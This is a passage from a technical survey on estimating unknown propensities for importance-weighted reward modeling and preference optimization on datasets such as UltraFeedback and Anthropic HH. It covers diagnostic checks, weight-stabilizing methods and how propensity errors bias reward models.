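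The claim matters because VRPO has no proven protection against a wrong reference policy on HH. Its double robustness guarantee covers a wrong reference policy when the auxiliary preference model is right, but only if the main reward-based model is also correctly specified. Ye and colleagues chose HH because they think its preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model.

VRPO is probably less sensitive to a poor reference policy than importance weighting is, because its correction terms use samples from the policy instead of importance weights. The DPO-style version that Ye and colleagues ran on HH divides by the reference policy's probabilities, but only inside the logarithm of the implied reward, so an error there doesn't multiply a pair's loss by an enormous factor. A small model can write plausible HH responses while its log-probabilities for the recorded ones are wrong by tens of nats.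 Calling such a model "well-specified" might therefore be fair for VRPO's purpose but not for DRPO, which divides by the probabilities of a surrogate built with the same recipe.

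## Checking the estimates and deciding whether to use them

Nobody knows the true propensities for UltraFeedback or Anthropic HH, so an analyst can't directly measure an estimate's errors. The closest substitute is to test the estimation method on a small dataset with known propensities.

### A rehearsal with known answers

1. Pick a few open models that resemble the real dataset's sources, including two siblings, and fix their mixing weights, system prompts and sampling settings.
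2. Have them answer some of the dataset's prompts. Save the token IDs and score every response under every model, which gives the true mixture probability.
3. Set the probabilities aside and reduce the rest to what the real dataset recorded, with the same trimming, the same missing labels and the same rule for choosing pairs.
4. Run the whole estimation procedure on this reduced copy, then subtract the true log-propensities from the estimates.

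The spread of these differences matters more than their average, which disappears when the analyst rescales the weights.

The analyst can also sample new responses from the target policy, score them with a fixed reward model, and check whether the weighted rehearsal data give the same average score. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, test their estimators similarly, using simulated rewards so that they know the right answer.

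The recorded probabilities used to check the estimates can themselves be wrong. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) sampled responses at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but their software recorded each token's probability before applying the temperature, so their weights didn't reflect the change. Rescoring a few responses independently would catch this error.

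Failing a rehearsal is more informative than passing one, because a procedure that can't recover the propensities of four open models is unlikely to recover those of 17 models, three of them closed. Passing doesn't show that the procedure works for closed models or human writers, since the rehearsal can't include them. The size of the rehearsal dataset also affects the result, because a surrogate trained on a few thousand responses will do worse than one trained on the full dataset.

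### Fit by source, length and quality

On the real data, the analyst can start by computing the surrogate's log-likelihood on held-out responses, broken down by source, length and whether the response was chosen or rejected. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, because even a perfect surrogate would predict some sources less well than others.

One way to interpret the estimates is to sample from the surrogate on the same prompts. If the surrogate is correct, its samples and the recorded responses have the same average log-probability. If the recorded responses average −310 and the samples average −280, the 30-nat gap means the surrogate doesn't match the data, although a gap of zero wouldn't prove that it does. For responses from open models, rescoring gives a more direct comparison.

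The breakdown by length can reveal errors that grow with each token, which give long responses far too much weight.

A constant error that affects only chosen responses would cancel, because every pair has exactly one chosen response. But such an error is still a warning sign that the estimates' accuracy depends on quality, which distorts the weights of good and poor pairs, as shown in the section on surrogates. If the dataset has scores, the analyst should also group responses by score.

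### Can a classifier spot the surrogate?

The analyst can also train a classifier to tell the surrogate's samples from the dataset's responses, then test it on new prompts. If the test set has equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means the classifier did no better than guessing. If both sets also had the same formatting and length limits, 90% accuracy means the surrogate's text differs noticeably from the dataset's.

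Classifier accuracy near 50% is only weak evidence that the surrogate's estimates are safe to use. For example, the section on surrogates described one whose log-probabilities were exactly right on 90% of responses and 30 nats too low on the rest. Even the best possible classifier could reach only 55% accuracy at telling the dataset's responses from that surrogate's samples, because it could recognize only the 10% of the dataset that the surrogate almost never produces. Yet those responses would dominate the weighted data.

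### The mean weight

Correct importance weights average 1 under the behavior policy, because

Σ μ(y|x) · π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1

so it seems natural to check whether the dataset's weights average about 1. With heavy-tailed weights, they usually won't. Suppose one response in a million has a correct weight of 900,000 and all the others have a weight of 0.1. The expected average is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A dataset the size of UltraFeedback has a 77% chance of containing none of the rare responses, in which case the average is 0.1. If it contains one, the average is 3.6.

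*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under conditions that often hold in large systems, accurate importance sampling needs about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target policy from the behavior policy. With far fewer samples, the average weight is unlikely to be close to 1. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30.5 nats over 305 tokens, which would require about 18 trillion responses.

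A low average can therefore come from correct weights, from propensities that are too high, or from a behavior policy that can't produce some of the target's responses. An average of 100 or more strongly suggests that some propensities are too low, because weights can't be negative and correct ones have at most a 1% chance of averaging that much.

Passing the check proves little. Weights based on the reference score all equal 1 at the start of training, whoever wrote the data.

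If the analyst can compute response probabilities under at least one component model, a more stable version of this check uses the ratio μ_k(y|x)/μ(y|x), which Huh and Seo use in their estimator. This ratio also averages 1 over the mixture, and it never exceeds 1/α_k. For an UltraFeedback model with a mixing weight of 1/17, the limit is 17, so any ratio well above that means the estimated mixture probability for that response is too low. With correct propensities, the average over the full dataset would have a standard error of about 0.008, so an average of even 1.05 would be a clear failure. However, this check reveals little about responses from models the analyst can't score.

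### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

For weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, the sum is 20 and the sum of squares is 260. The effective sample size (ESS) is 20²/260, or about 1.5 out of 5, because one example supplies 80% of the total weight. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ESS.

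With correct weights and enough data, ESS/n approaches 1/(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far the target policy is from the behavior policy. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews this connection and shows that the same divergence governs how many samples importance sampling needs.

Errors in the propensities also lower the ESS. Suppose the target and behavior policies are identical, so every correct weight is 1, but the estimated log-propensities have normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. In a large enough sample, the ESS is e^(−s²) times the number of responses, which is 78% of them for s = 0.5, 37% for s = 1 and 1.8% for s = 2. The rehearsal provides an estimate of s.

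A high ESS doesn't mean the weights are right. In the one-in-a-million example, a dataset with none of the rare responses has equal weights and therefore the maximum ESS, 255,864. Adding a single rare response would cut the ESS to about 1.06.

Comparing several estimators can reveal problems that the ESS doesn't. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) estimates the behavior policies of tutoring systems and uses the systems' logs to learn new policies. When the new policy differs greatly from the old one, the ESS drops and the estimators disagree.

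### How language-model training uses it

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in the effective sample size (ESS) reliably predicted that training was about to fail. Capping the weights delayed the failure but didn't prevent it.

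One method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the current effective sample size (ESS) fraction divided by its normal value. If the fraction drops from a normal value of 0.9 to 0.1, the learning rate falls to a third. Combined with another change that reduces variance, this adjustment matched the best accuracy of ordinary training on a tool-use task in about 42 hours instead of 105.

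Fakoor and colleagues use the effective sample size (ESS) fraction to cap each token's weight and to set the strength of a penalty that keeps the model near the policy that generated the data. They trained Qwen3-8B on responses from an 8-bit copy of the model. By iteration 30, a standard method had fallen below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while theirs stayed above it. They ran each configuration only once, and their method also collapsed in the test at temperature 0.6.

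They compute the ESS over tokens, which can be high even when the ESS over whole responses is very low. In the mild mismatch from the section on classifiers, the token-level ESS is 95%, but the whole-response ESS for 305-token responses is about one in 3 million.

These training systems record, at least approximately, the probabilities they sampled with, so a low effective sample size (ESS) mostly reflects a real difference between policies. When the probabilities are reconstructed, a low ESS may instead reflect estimation error, which a lower learning rate won't correct.

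### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. In the two-response example from the first section, response B has a weight of 3 and the correct average loss is 0.50. A cap of 2 lowers the expected estimate to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.36, and more data won't raise it. Because a loss is never negative, clipping can only lower this kind of estimate.

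Some methods set a minimum value for the estimated propensity. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010), an early approach to unknown logging policies, estimates the probability of each ad by regression and uses a threshold to keep the calculation stable. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) also truncates estimated propensities, and notes that this adds bias.

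With long responses, almost every denominator would equal the floor, so the weights would depend only on the target policy, as they do in WPO. Capping the weight makes more sense for text.

*RL-PLUS* (2025) estimates an unknown outside policy at the level of individual tokens. It combines an earlier version of the model in training with a uniform policy, which keeps the denominator for any token from getting close to zero. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) is designed for noisy propensities and replaces the ordinary average with one less sensitive to extreme weights.

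### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples, which is the same as rescaling the weights to average 1. This removes errors that all the weights share and makes the estimate vary less between samples. In the two-response example, self-normalization changes the estimate from 0.30 to 0.40 when one of the ten logged responses is a B, and from 0.90 to 0.60 when four are.

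Self-normalization biases the estimate toward the behavior policy's average, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate. With a single logged response, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that response's loss. Self-normalization doesn't fix poor overlap. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that it needs about as many samples as ordinary importance sampling.

The analyst can normalize the weights over the whole dataset or separately for each prompt. Normalizing by prompt removes errors that affect all the responses to a prompt equally, such as a surrogate that gives too little probability to code. But binarized UltraFeedback has one pair per prompt, so every pair would get a weight of 1 and the correction would have no effect.

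### Flattening the weights

Flattening raises each weight to a power a between 0 and 1. It keeps the weights in the same order but brings them closer together. Here is the effect of clipping and flattening on the weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16:

| Treatment | Largest weight | Its share of the total | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Clip at 8 | 8 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 3.2 |
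| Exponent 0.25 | 2 | 33% | 4.5 |

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, show which policy the flattened data represent. With correct propensities and normalization by prompt, it is the policy proportional to

π(y|x)ᵃ · μ(y|x)¹⁻ᵃ

In the two-response example with a = 0.5, this in-between policy answers A 62% of the time and has an average loss of 0.39, compared with 0.30 for the behavior policy and 0.50 for the target. The bias is the 0.11 difference between its loss and the target's. Flattening also shrinks errors in the log-propensities, so an error of 3 nats becomes 1.5.

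For each prompt, their method automatically picks the largest exponent that keeps the ESS above a set fraction of the number of responses. If the fraction is one half, the five weights in the table need an exponent of about 0.65, which reduces the weight of 16 to about 6.

In tests on math problems, using responses from a policy 32 steps out of date, choosing the exponent separately for each prompt gave an average accuracy of 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 18.5% for a Llama model. The best alternatives reached 42.3% and 16.2%. Because the exponent varies by prompt, the data no longer represent one fixed blend of the two policies. The bias from choosing the exponent on small groups is unknown.

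### Reporting a range

The analyst can report every value of the weighted average consistent with a stated amount of error, instead of a single value. If each true propensity is within a factor Γ of its estimate, each true weight is between w/Γ and wΓ, where w is the estimated weight.

To find the highest possible self-normalized average, the analyst sorts the responses by loss, multiplies the weights above some cutoff by Γ, divides the others by Γ, and tries every cutoff. Reversing the two gives the lowest. For ten logged responses with eight A's and two B's, the results are:

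| Γ | Lowest average loss | Highest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The behavior policy's average loss is 0.30, so the conclusion that the target policy has a higher loss holds for any Γ up to about 2.4. That threshold is worth reporting because it lets readers judge whether the propensities are that accurate.

For long responses, they often won't be. Even the surrogate that was 1% too low on every token has Γ = 21, and a pair's weight contains two propensities, so its factor is Γ², or more than 400. The rehearsal can help in choosing a realistic Γ. The same calculation also gives a range for the difference in held-out loss between a weighted and an unweighted reward model. If that range includes zero, the data don't show that weighting helped.

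No value of Γ accounts for responses that the behavior policy can't produce. If the target policy can produce such responses, the data give only bounds on its average loss, even with unlimited samples, as Chen, Zhuang and colleagues explain. For example, suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and 10% of the target policy's responses are impossible under the behavior policy. If the average loss on the other 90% is 0.50, the overall average is between 0.45 and 0.55.

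### When the checks fail

None of these checks has an agreed cutoff. If the estimates do poorly on them, the simplest choice is to train without weights. The model then fits the mix of responses in the dataset, which may not be the mix the analyst wants, but no handful of responses dominates training. If the responses have source labels, the analyst can still drop sources that are very unlike the target policy.

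Collecting fresh responses from the target policy, with new judgments, avoids the need to estimate propensities. The ESS helps in deciding whether this is worth the cost. If weighting a large dataset leaves an ESS of 400, then 400 new judgments would be about as informative. A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

Jin and Syrgkanis study logs in which users chose the model, so a model's ratings partly reflect who chose it. They prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, plus the ability to rerun each model on stored prompts, is enough to determine how good each model is. The large log helps only by making the estimate more precise. They tried six ways of using it, and none was best in every setting. UltraFeedback doesn't have this selection problem because its builders assigned models at random.

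Other methods need no propensity. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, train on responses from unknown sources by minimizing

[ log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β + log Z(x) ]²

This method turns the exact solution behind DPO into a regression. It requires a reward for each response instead of a preference between two, and it estimates Z(x) from 24 reference-model responses per prompt. On four math benchmarks, the offline version averaged 38.3% with a small Qwen3 model, compared with 37.0% for DPO. The formula doesn't include the behavior policy, but that policy still determines which responses the model trains on. The offline data came from one known model and the reference model, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a pool as varied as UltraFeedback's.

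*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ratio π/μ by replacing it with 1 + log(π/μ), which is never larger than the ratio. The unknown log μ then contributes only a constant that does not affect training, and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning with each response weighted by its reward. The two expressions are equal only when the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 10, the substitute is 3.3, so the method optimizes a loose lower bound once the policy has moved away from the data.

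If the original system still runs, the analyst can work with types of response instead of exact wording. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) sorts logged responses into a few learned types and estimates which type works best for each prompt. The method then samples from the original system until it produces a response of that type. A type with a 20% chance takes five attempts on average, even if each particular response has a probability of 10⁻³¹. The method can only choose among responses the original system already produces.

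For agents that act over many steps, a learned simulator can replace the weights. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, assume that the logs come from an unknown mixture of models. They train a simulator to predict what the environment, such as a shopping website, shows after each action. The new agent then acts in the simulator, and a separate predictor estimates its rewards. This approach ranked agents more accurately than standard methods across several kinds of task. Errors can build up from step to step. The simulator also stays close to what the logs contain, so its estimates are least reliable when an agent visits pages that aren't in the logs.

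## How propensity errors bias an importance-weighted reward model

Importance weighting is meant to make the recorded pairs representative of pairs from the target policy. Errors in the estimated propensities make them representative of a different distribution, and the reward model fits that one instead. Whether this changes the model's scores depends on whether it could have represented people's preferences exactly.

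### What the weighted fit converges to

Let μ̂ be the estimated behavior policy. For any loss ℓ,

average of (π/μ̂)·ℓ under μ = Σ μ(y|x) · [ π(y|x)/μ̂(y|x) ] · ℓ(x,y)

= Σ π(y|x) · [ μ(y|x)/μ̂(y|x) ] · ℓ(x,y)

As data accumulate, training therefore converges to the best fit under the target distribution multiplied by μ/μ̂ and rescaled to sum to 1. If a response's estimated propensity is a third of its true value, the response gets three times the weight it should. The same formula holds for preference data, with pair densities in place of single-response probabilities.

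In the two-response example from the first section, suppose the analyst estimates the propensities of A and B as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted data then represent a policy that answers A 23% of the time instead of 40%.

An error that multiplies every propensity by the same factor does no harm, because rescaling removes it. If the factor differs between prompts but is the same for all responses to a prompt, the error changes only how much each prompt counts.

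### When errors only add noise

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network can represent the true reward. Take a pair in which the first response wins with probability p, and let d be the difference between the network's scores. The expected loss for that pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = p. Multiplying the loss by 3, or by 400, doesn't move that minimum. The true reward gives the lowest possible loss on every pair at once, so any positive weights lead to the same reward model in the limit, provided the data can contain every response the target policy produces.

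The errors still make the fit noisier. In the previous section's example, errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat cut the effective sample size to 37% of the responses. A pair's weight contains two such errors, so the effective sample size falls to 14% of the pairs if the errors are independent. The 61,100 training pairs in binarized UltraFeedback would then be about as informative as 8,300 equally weighted ones.

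If the reward model can represent the true reward function, the analyst has no reason to weight, because the unweighted fit converges to the same limit with less noise. Weighting is useful only when the model is misspecified, which is also when propensity errors can bias it.

This analysis assumes that a pair's weight depends on the two texts and not on which one won. If the weight is a when the first response wins and b when the second wins, the learned difference in reward is the true difference plus log(a/b), even with a perfect network and unlimited data. A surrogate can cause this bias if it is trained only on chosen responses and then scores those same responses. Suppose memorization raises the log-probability of a long response by 3 nats when it was the chosen one, and that of a short response by 1 nat. The learned advantage of the long response is then 2 lower than it should be. Cross-fitting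 prevents this because it scores each response with a surrogate that was not trained on that response.

### A propensity error that reverses a length preference

Suppose a misspecified reward model can score a response only by its length, as θ × length. Three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, measured in hundreds of tokens beyond the shortest. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so people like the middle one best. The dataset contains only comparisons of length 0 with length 1 and of length 1 with length 2.

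In the first pair, the longer response wins with probability σ(1), or 73%. In the second, it wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. The model has to give the longer response the same chance, σ(θ), in both pairs, because the lengths differ by one unit each time. The best fit sets σ(θ) to the weighted average of 73% and 27%:

| Weights | Fitted chance that the longer response wins | θ |
|---|---|---|
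| Equal | 50% | 0 |
| Pair (0, 1) tripled | 62% | 0.47 |
| Pair (1, 2) tripled | 38% | −0.47 |

If the target policy produces both pairs equally often, the correct value of θ is 0. A propensity error that triples the weight of one pair makes the model score long responses higher, and the same error on the other pair makes it score short ones higher. The middle response is in both pairs, so an error in its propensity cancels out. The sign of θ therefore depends on whether the propensity estimates are too low for the shortest response or for the longest.

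The checks in the previous section could easily miss this bias. With half the comparisons at weight 3 and half at weight 1, the effective sample size is 80% of the total, which would not raise concern. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling noise in θ is only about 0.07, so the wrong estimate would also look precise. A policy trained to maximize the score would move toward the longest or the shortest response, even though both have a true reward of 0.

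The problem disappears if the model can also use the square of the length. The score 2 × length − length² equals 0, 1 and 0 at the three lengths, so the model can represent the truth and every set of positive weights gives the same fit. Nobody knows which features a real reward model is missing, but if the weighted and unweighted versions of a larger network disagree less than those of a smaller one, that is some evidence that the larger network is less misspecified.

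*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) studies the general version of this problem, in which a learner corrects a biased sample with estimated weights. Its analysis uses "distributional stability", which concerns how much a learner's output can change when the weights on its training examples change. The length model is unstable in this sense because its two pairs pull θ in opposite directions. If the longer response had won 73% of the time in both pairs, θ would have stayed at 1 whatever the weights.

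### When no reward can fit the preferences

A bigger network can't remove all misspecification, since the Bradley–Terry model itself may be wrong. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that n items have n(n − 1)/2 independent win probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For four responses to a prompt, three differences in reward must account for six probabilities.

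*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no reward reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution that the responses come from, even if the model can give every response its own score. The fitted reward always reproduces each response's average win rate against a fresh draw from that distribution. A propensity error changes the distribution, and so changes the average win rates that the reward has to match.

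The same paper has an example in which three judges each rank three responses consistently, but as a group they prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. If all three responses are equally common, the best fit gives them equal rewards. If the estimated propensity of y₂ is half its true value, both pairs that contain y₂ count double, and the best-fitting rewards become 0.17 for y₁, 0 for y₂ and −0.17 for y₃. The model then gives y₁ a 58% chance of beating y₃, although the judges prefer y₃ two times out of three.

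Such cycles are a more realistic worry for Anthropic HH, where many crowdworkers each compared two responses, than for UltraFeedback. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored every response to a prompt, and preferences based on those scores can't form a cycle.

### How the error grows with length

If the estimated log-probability is 0.01 nats too low on each token, the weight of a 300-token response is about 20 times too large, and the weight of a pair of such responses is about 400 times too large.

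If every response had 300 tokens and the same error, this factor would cancel. In practice lengths vary, and the error then favors pairs of long responses. Suppose the three responses in the length example have 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The shorter pair has 300 tokens in total and the longer pair has 500, so an error of ε nats per token multiplies the longer pair's relative weight by e²⁰⁰ᵋ:

| Propensity too low by (nats per token) | Relative weight of the longer pair | θ |
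|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | −0.09 |
| 0.0055 | 3 | −0.47 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | −0.74 |
| 0.02 | 55 | −0.96 |

The section on rescoring reported gaps of about 0.001 nats per token between two 16-bit programs and 0.01–0.02 for some 8-bit samplers. A gap of 0.001 would barely matter here, but 0.01–0.02 would give the reward model a strong preference for short answers that it would not have with the correct weights.

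Errors that vary randomly from token to token partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the response's length. Over 300 tokens, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token add up to about 1.7 nats, while a steady error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats. It therefore makes sense to look for steady errors first, and the breakdown by length in the previous section can help find them.

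Research on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced, has a formal version of this result. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, consider a behavior policy estimated from separate data, with a relative error of at most δ in each step's probability. For nonnegative rewards and H steps, they prove that

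bias ≤ max{ (1/(1 − δ))ᴴ − 1, 1 − (1/(1 + δ))ᴴ } × true value

With δ = 0.01 and H = 300, the first expression is 19.4 and the second is 0.95. Underestimated propensities can make the estimate about 20 times too large, while overestimated ones can only shrink it toward zero.

The exponential growth in the proven bound can actually occur. Liu and colleagues constructed a task in which the behavior policy chooses between two actions at random at each step, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. If the estimated probability of each action in that sequence is too low by a fraction δ, the expected estimate after H steps is exactly (1 − δ)⁻ᴴ instead of 1. They also simulated an agent that takes 15 steps on a map, with five possible moves at each step. Average errors as small as 0.06 in the estimated probabilities produced errors of more than 50% in the estimated value of a policy.

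Predicting the feedback helps, but propensity errors still accumulate. For a doubly robust estimator that works step by step, Farajtabar and colleagues show that the bias at each step is the product of the propensity error at that step, the prediction error, and the ratio μ/μ̂ accumulated over all earlier steps. A perfect prediction removes the bias, but late in a long response, even a small prediction error can be multiplied by a very large accumulated ratio.

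### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

The most direct test of a weighted reward model for language is off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose. It needs no new responses or judgments after the first round:

1. Fine-tune a language model, sample pairs of responses from it, and collect judgments.
2. Train a reward model on the pairs with equal weights.
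3. Train the policy against that reward model for 100,000 samples.
4. Compute each pair's importance weight for the current policy.
5. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
6. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, with the Kullback–Leibler penalty now anchored to the policy from the end of the previous stage.

Steps 4 to 6 can then repeat. Refitting the reward model after every update would be ideal, but it would take far too much computation.

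Their main theorem bounds how far the weighted fit is from the best available one. Let φ̃ be the fitted parameters, φ* the best available parameters for the current policy π, W the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on a pair, and N the number of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(φ̃) − L_π(φ*) ≤ 4W·R_N + W·C·√( (2/N) · ln(2/δ) )

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network could fit random labels. For suitably limited networks, it shrinks as N grows. With the 278,496 pairs in the experiments, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.005W. If the largest weight is 400, that term alone is 2.1, three times the loss of a model that scores every response equally. With estimated propensities, the fit would also no longer approach φ*, but rather the best parameters for π multiplied by μ/μ̂.

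Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on the same tasks as in their comparison of DPO and WPO: the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts and a version of the Alpaca-Farm chat data limited to short exchanges. The reward model that judged the final answers also labeled the training pairs:

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
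| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summarization are large, and those on chat are 2–4 points. Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano labeled the pairs and judged the results instead, the win rate on summarization rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and then 70.4%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular judge. The three stages take 653 minutes, modestly longer than the 549 for ordinary RLHF.

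### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The full method makes several changes at once, and the weights may matter least. In the single-run test from the section on the reference model's score, moving the penalty's anchor raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% without any reweighting. Two-stage OCRM reached only 68.6%. Resetting the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts rewards during training, added just 0.4 points to ordinary RLHF.

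The 1.1-point difference between moving the anchor and the two-stage method is well within the noise, since win rates for the same model and task had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points across three runs. Three-stage OCRM, at 71.7%, has a more convincing lead.

Even that lead may come from retraining rather than from the weights. A retrained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may get less reward for doing so under the second. Retraining the reward model with all weights equal would separate this effect from the weighting, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report that experiment.

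Their weights were in any case nearly equal, since their exponent of 0.001 turns even a log-ratio of 100 into a weight of just 1.1. For a pair of 106-token responses, the longest in the chat data, a log-ratio of 100 means a difference of about 0.5 nats on every token. They also tried larger exponents on the summarization task, again with one run each:

| Exponent | Weight when the log-ratio is 100 | Win rate |
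|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

Ordinary RLHF scored 64.4% in this comparison. The results show no consistent trend as the weights become stronger, although we would expect one if the weights were responsible for the gains.

The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights. The policy picks a point on a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Ordinary RLHF improved the true reward at first and then made it worse, while the weighted version came close to the best possible policy in three rounds. This toy problem matches the situation the theory describes, with a badly misspecified reward model, exact propensities and only two dimensions.

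OCRM with an exponent of 0.001 would probably run without trouble on UltraFeedback or HH, even with poor propensities. An error of 30 nats would change a pair's weight by only 3%, and tripling the true weight ratio in the length example would move θ by 0.0005. The errors would do little harm only because the method hardly uses the propensities at this exponent. Ackermann and colleagues list the need for known propensities as a limitation and leave open how to use preference data from other policies.

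### A test with estimated weights

In *Beyond IPS*, a study of online advertising, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained to predict clicks with and without estimated importance weights. This comparison is missing for language models. They wanted to predict which of several candidate ad-ranking policies would get the most clicks, using logs with no propensities. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell logged ads from the ads that the candidates would have shown, then converted its outputs into weights.

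Their simulator has 10,000 users and 1,000 ads, so the right answers are known. The table divides the results by overlap, measured as the effective sample size of the true weights relative to the number of logged ads:

| Overlap | Best policy found, unweighted | Best policy found, weighted | Error in predicted value, unweighted | Error in predicted value, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 67% | 81% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
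| 0.4–0.7 | 87% | 91% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 96% | 98% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The weights helped most when the candidates differed most from the logs, and slightly increased the error when the two were similar. Capping the weights at 1, so that no ad counts extra, removed most of the benefit when overlap was low. So the size of the weights clearly mattered here, unlike in the OCRM experiments.

On real traffic from Meta, weighting raised the chance of finding the best of five candidates from 36% to 40% and cut the average error in predicted value from 14.1% to 11.6%. The increase from 36% to 40% is weak evidence that weighting helps find the best candidate, because the top two were nearly tied and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples.

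Malmir and colleagues also prove an error bound whose terms include the reward model's misspecification and the average error in the weights. These terms are added together, so the bound grows with the weight error even when the model is well specified. This is too pessimistic, because a well-specified model has the same limit under any positive weights. The bound is also very loose. With five candidates and their limit on the loss, an average weight error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.83 in a predicted click probability.

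These results show that estimated weights can improve a reward model, but the conditions were much easier than they are for text. The policy made one choice among ten ads instead of hundreds of choices among thousands of tokens, and even the worst overlap tested was 0.25. Weights for whole responses often have an effective sample size thousands of times smaller.

### Adapting the reward model without propensities

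A different approach changes which features the reward model uses instead of how much weight each pair gets. Wu and Choudhury (2025) propose DIAL in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. DIAL needs labeled pairs from a source, such as a public dataset, and unlabeled responses from a target, such as the policy in training.

DIAL adds two small outputs to a language model. One is an ordinary reward, trained on the labeled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other is a critic, trained to tell source responses from target responses using the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each response. The language model then adjusts its embeddings to make the two sets harder to tell apart. If it succeeds, the reward has to rely on features that both sets share.

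DIAL doesn't divide by a propensity, so closed models and human writers pose no special problem, and errors don't multiply over the length of a response. It also doesn't require the source to cover the target, because it measures the gap between the two sets with the Wasserstein distance, which is finite even if they don't overlap. This is roughly the least average distance needed to move one set onto the other.

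Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on the problem that OCRM addresses. They trained a policy to answer or refuse questions that sound harmful, and after each epoch they adapted the reward model to new responses from the policy. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. In other tests, DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer from English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese ones, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labeled safety examples. They compared DIAL with several unweighted reward models, but not with an importance-weighted one.

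The method doesn't need propensities, but it relies on an assumption about which responses are alike. In the length example, suppose people have compared only responses of lengths 0 and 1, and the policy now writes lengths 1 and 2 equally often. To make the two sets match while keeping lengths 0 and 1 distinct, the model must give lengths 0 and 2 the same embedding, and therefore the same reward. This is correct if the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, but if they are 0, 1 and 2, the model will give the best response the same reward as the worst, and nothing in the unlabeled responses would reveal the mistake.

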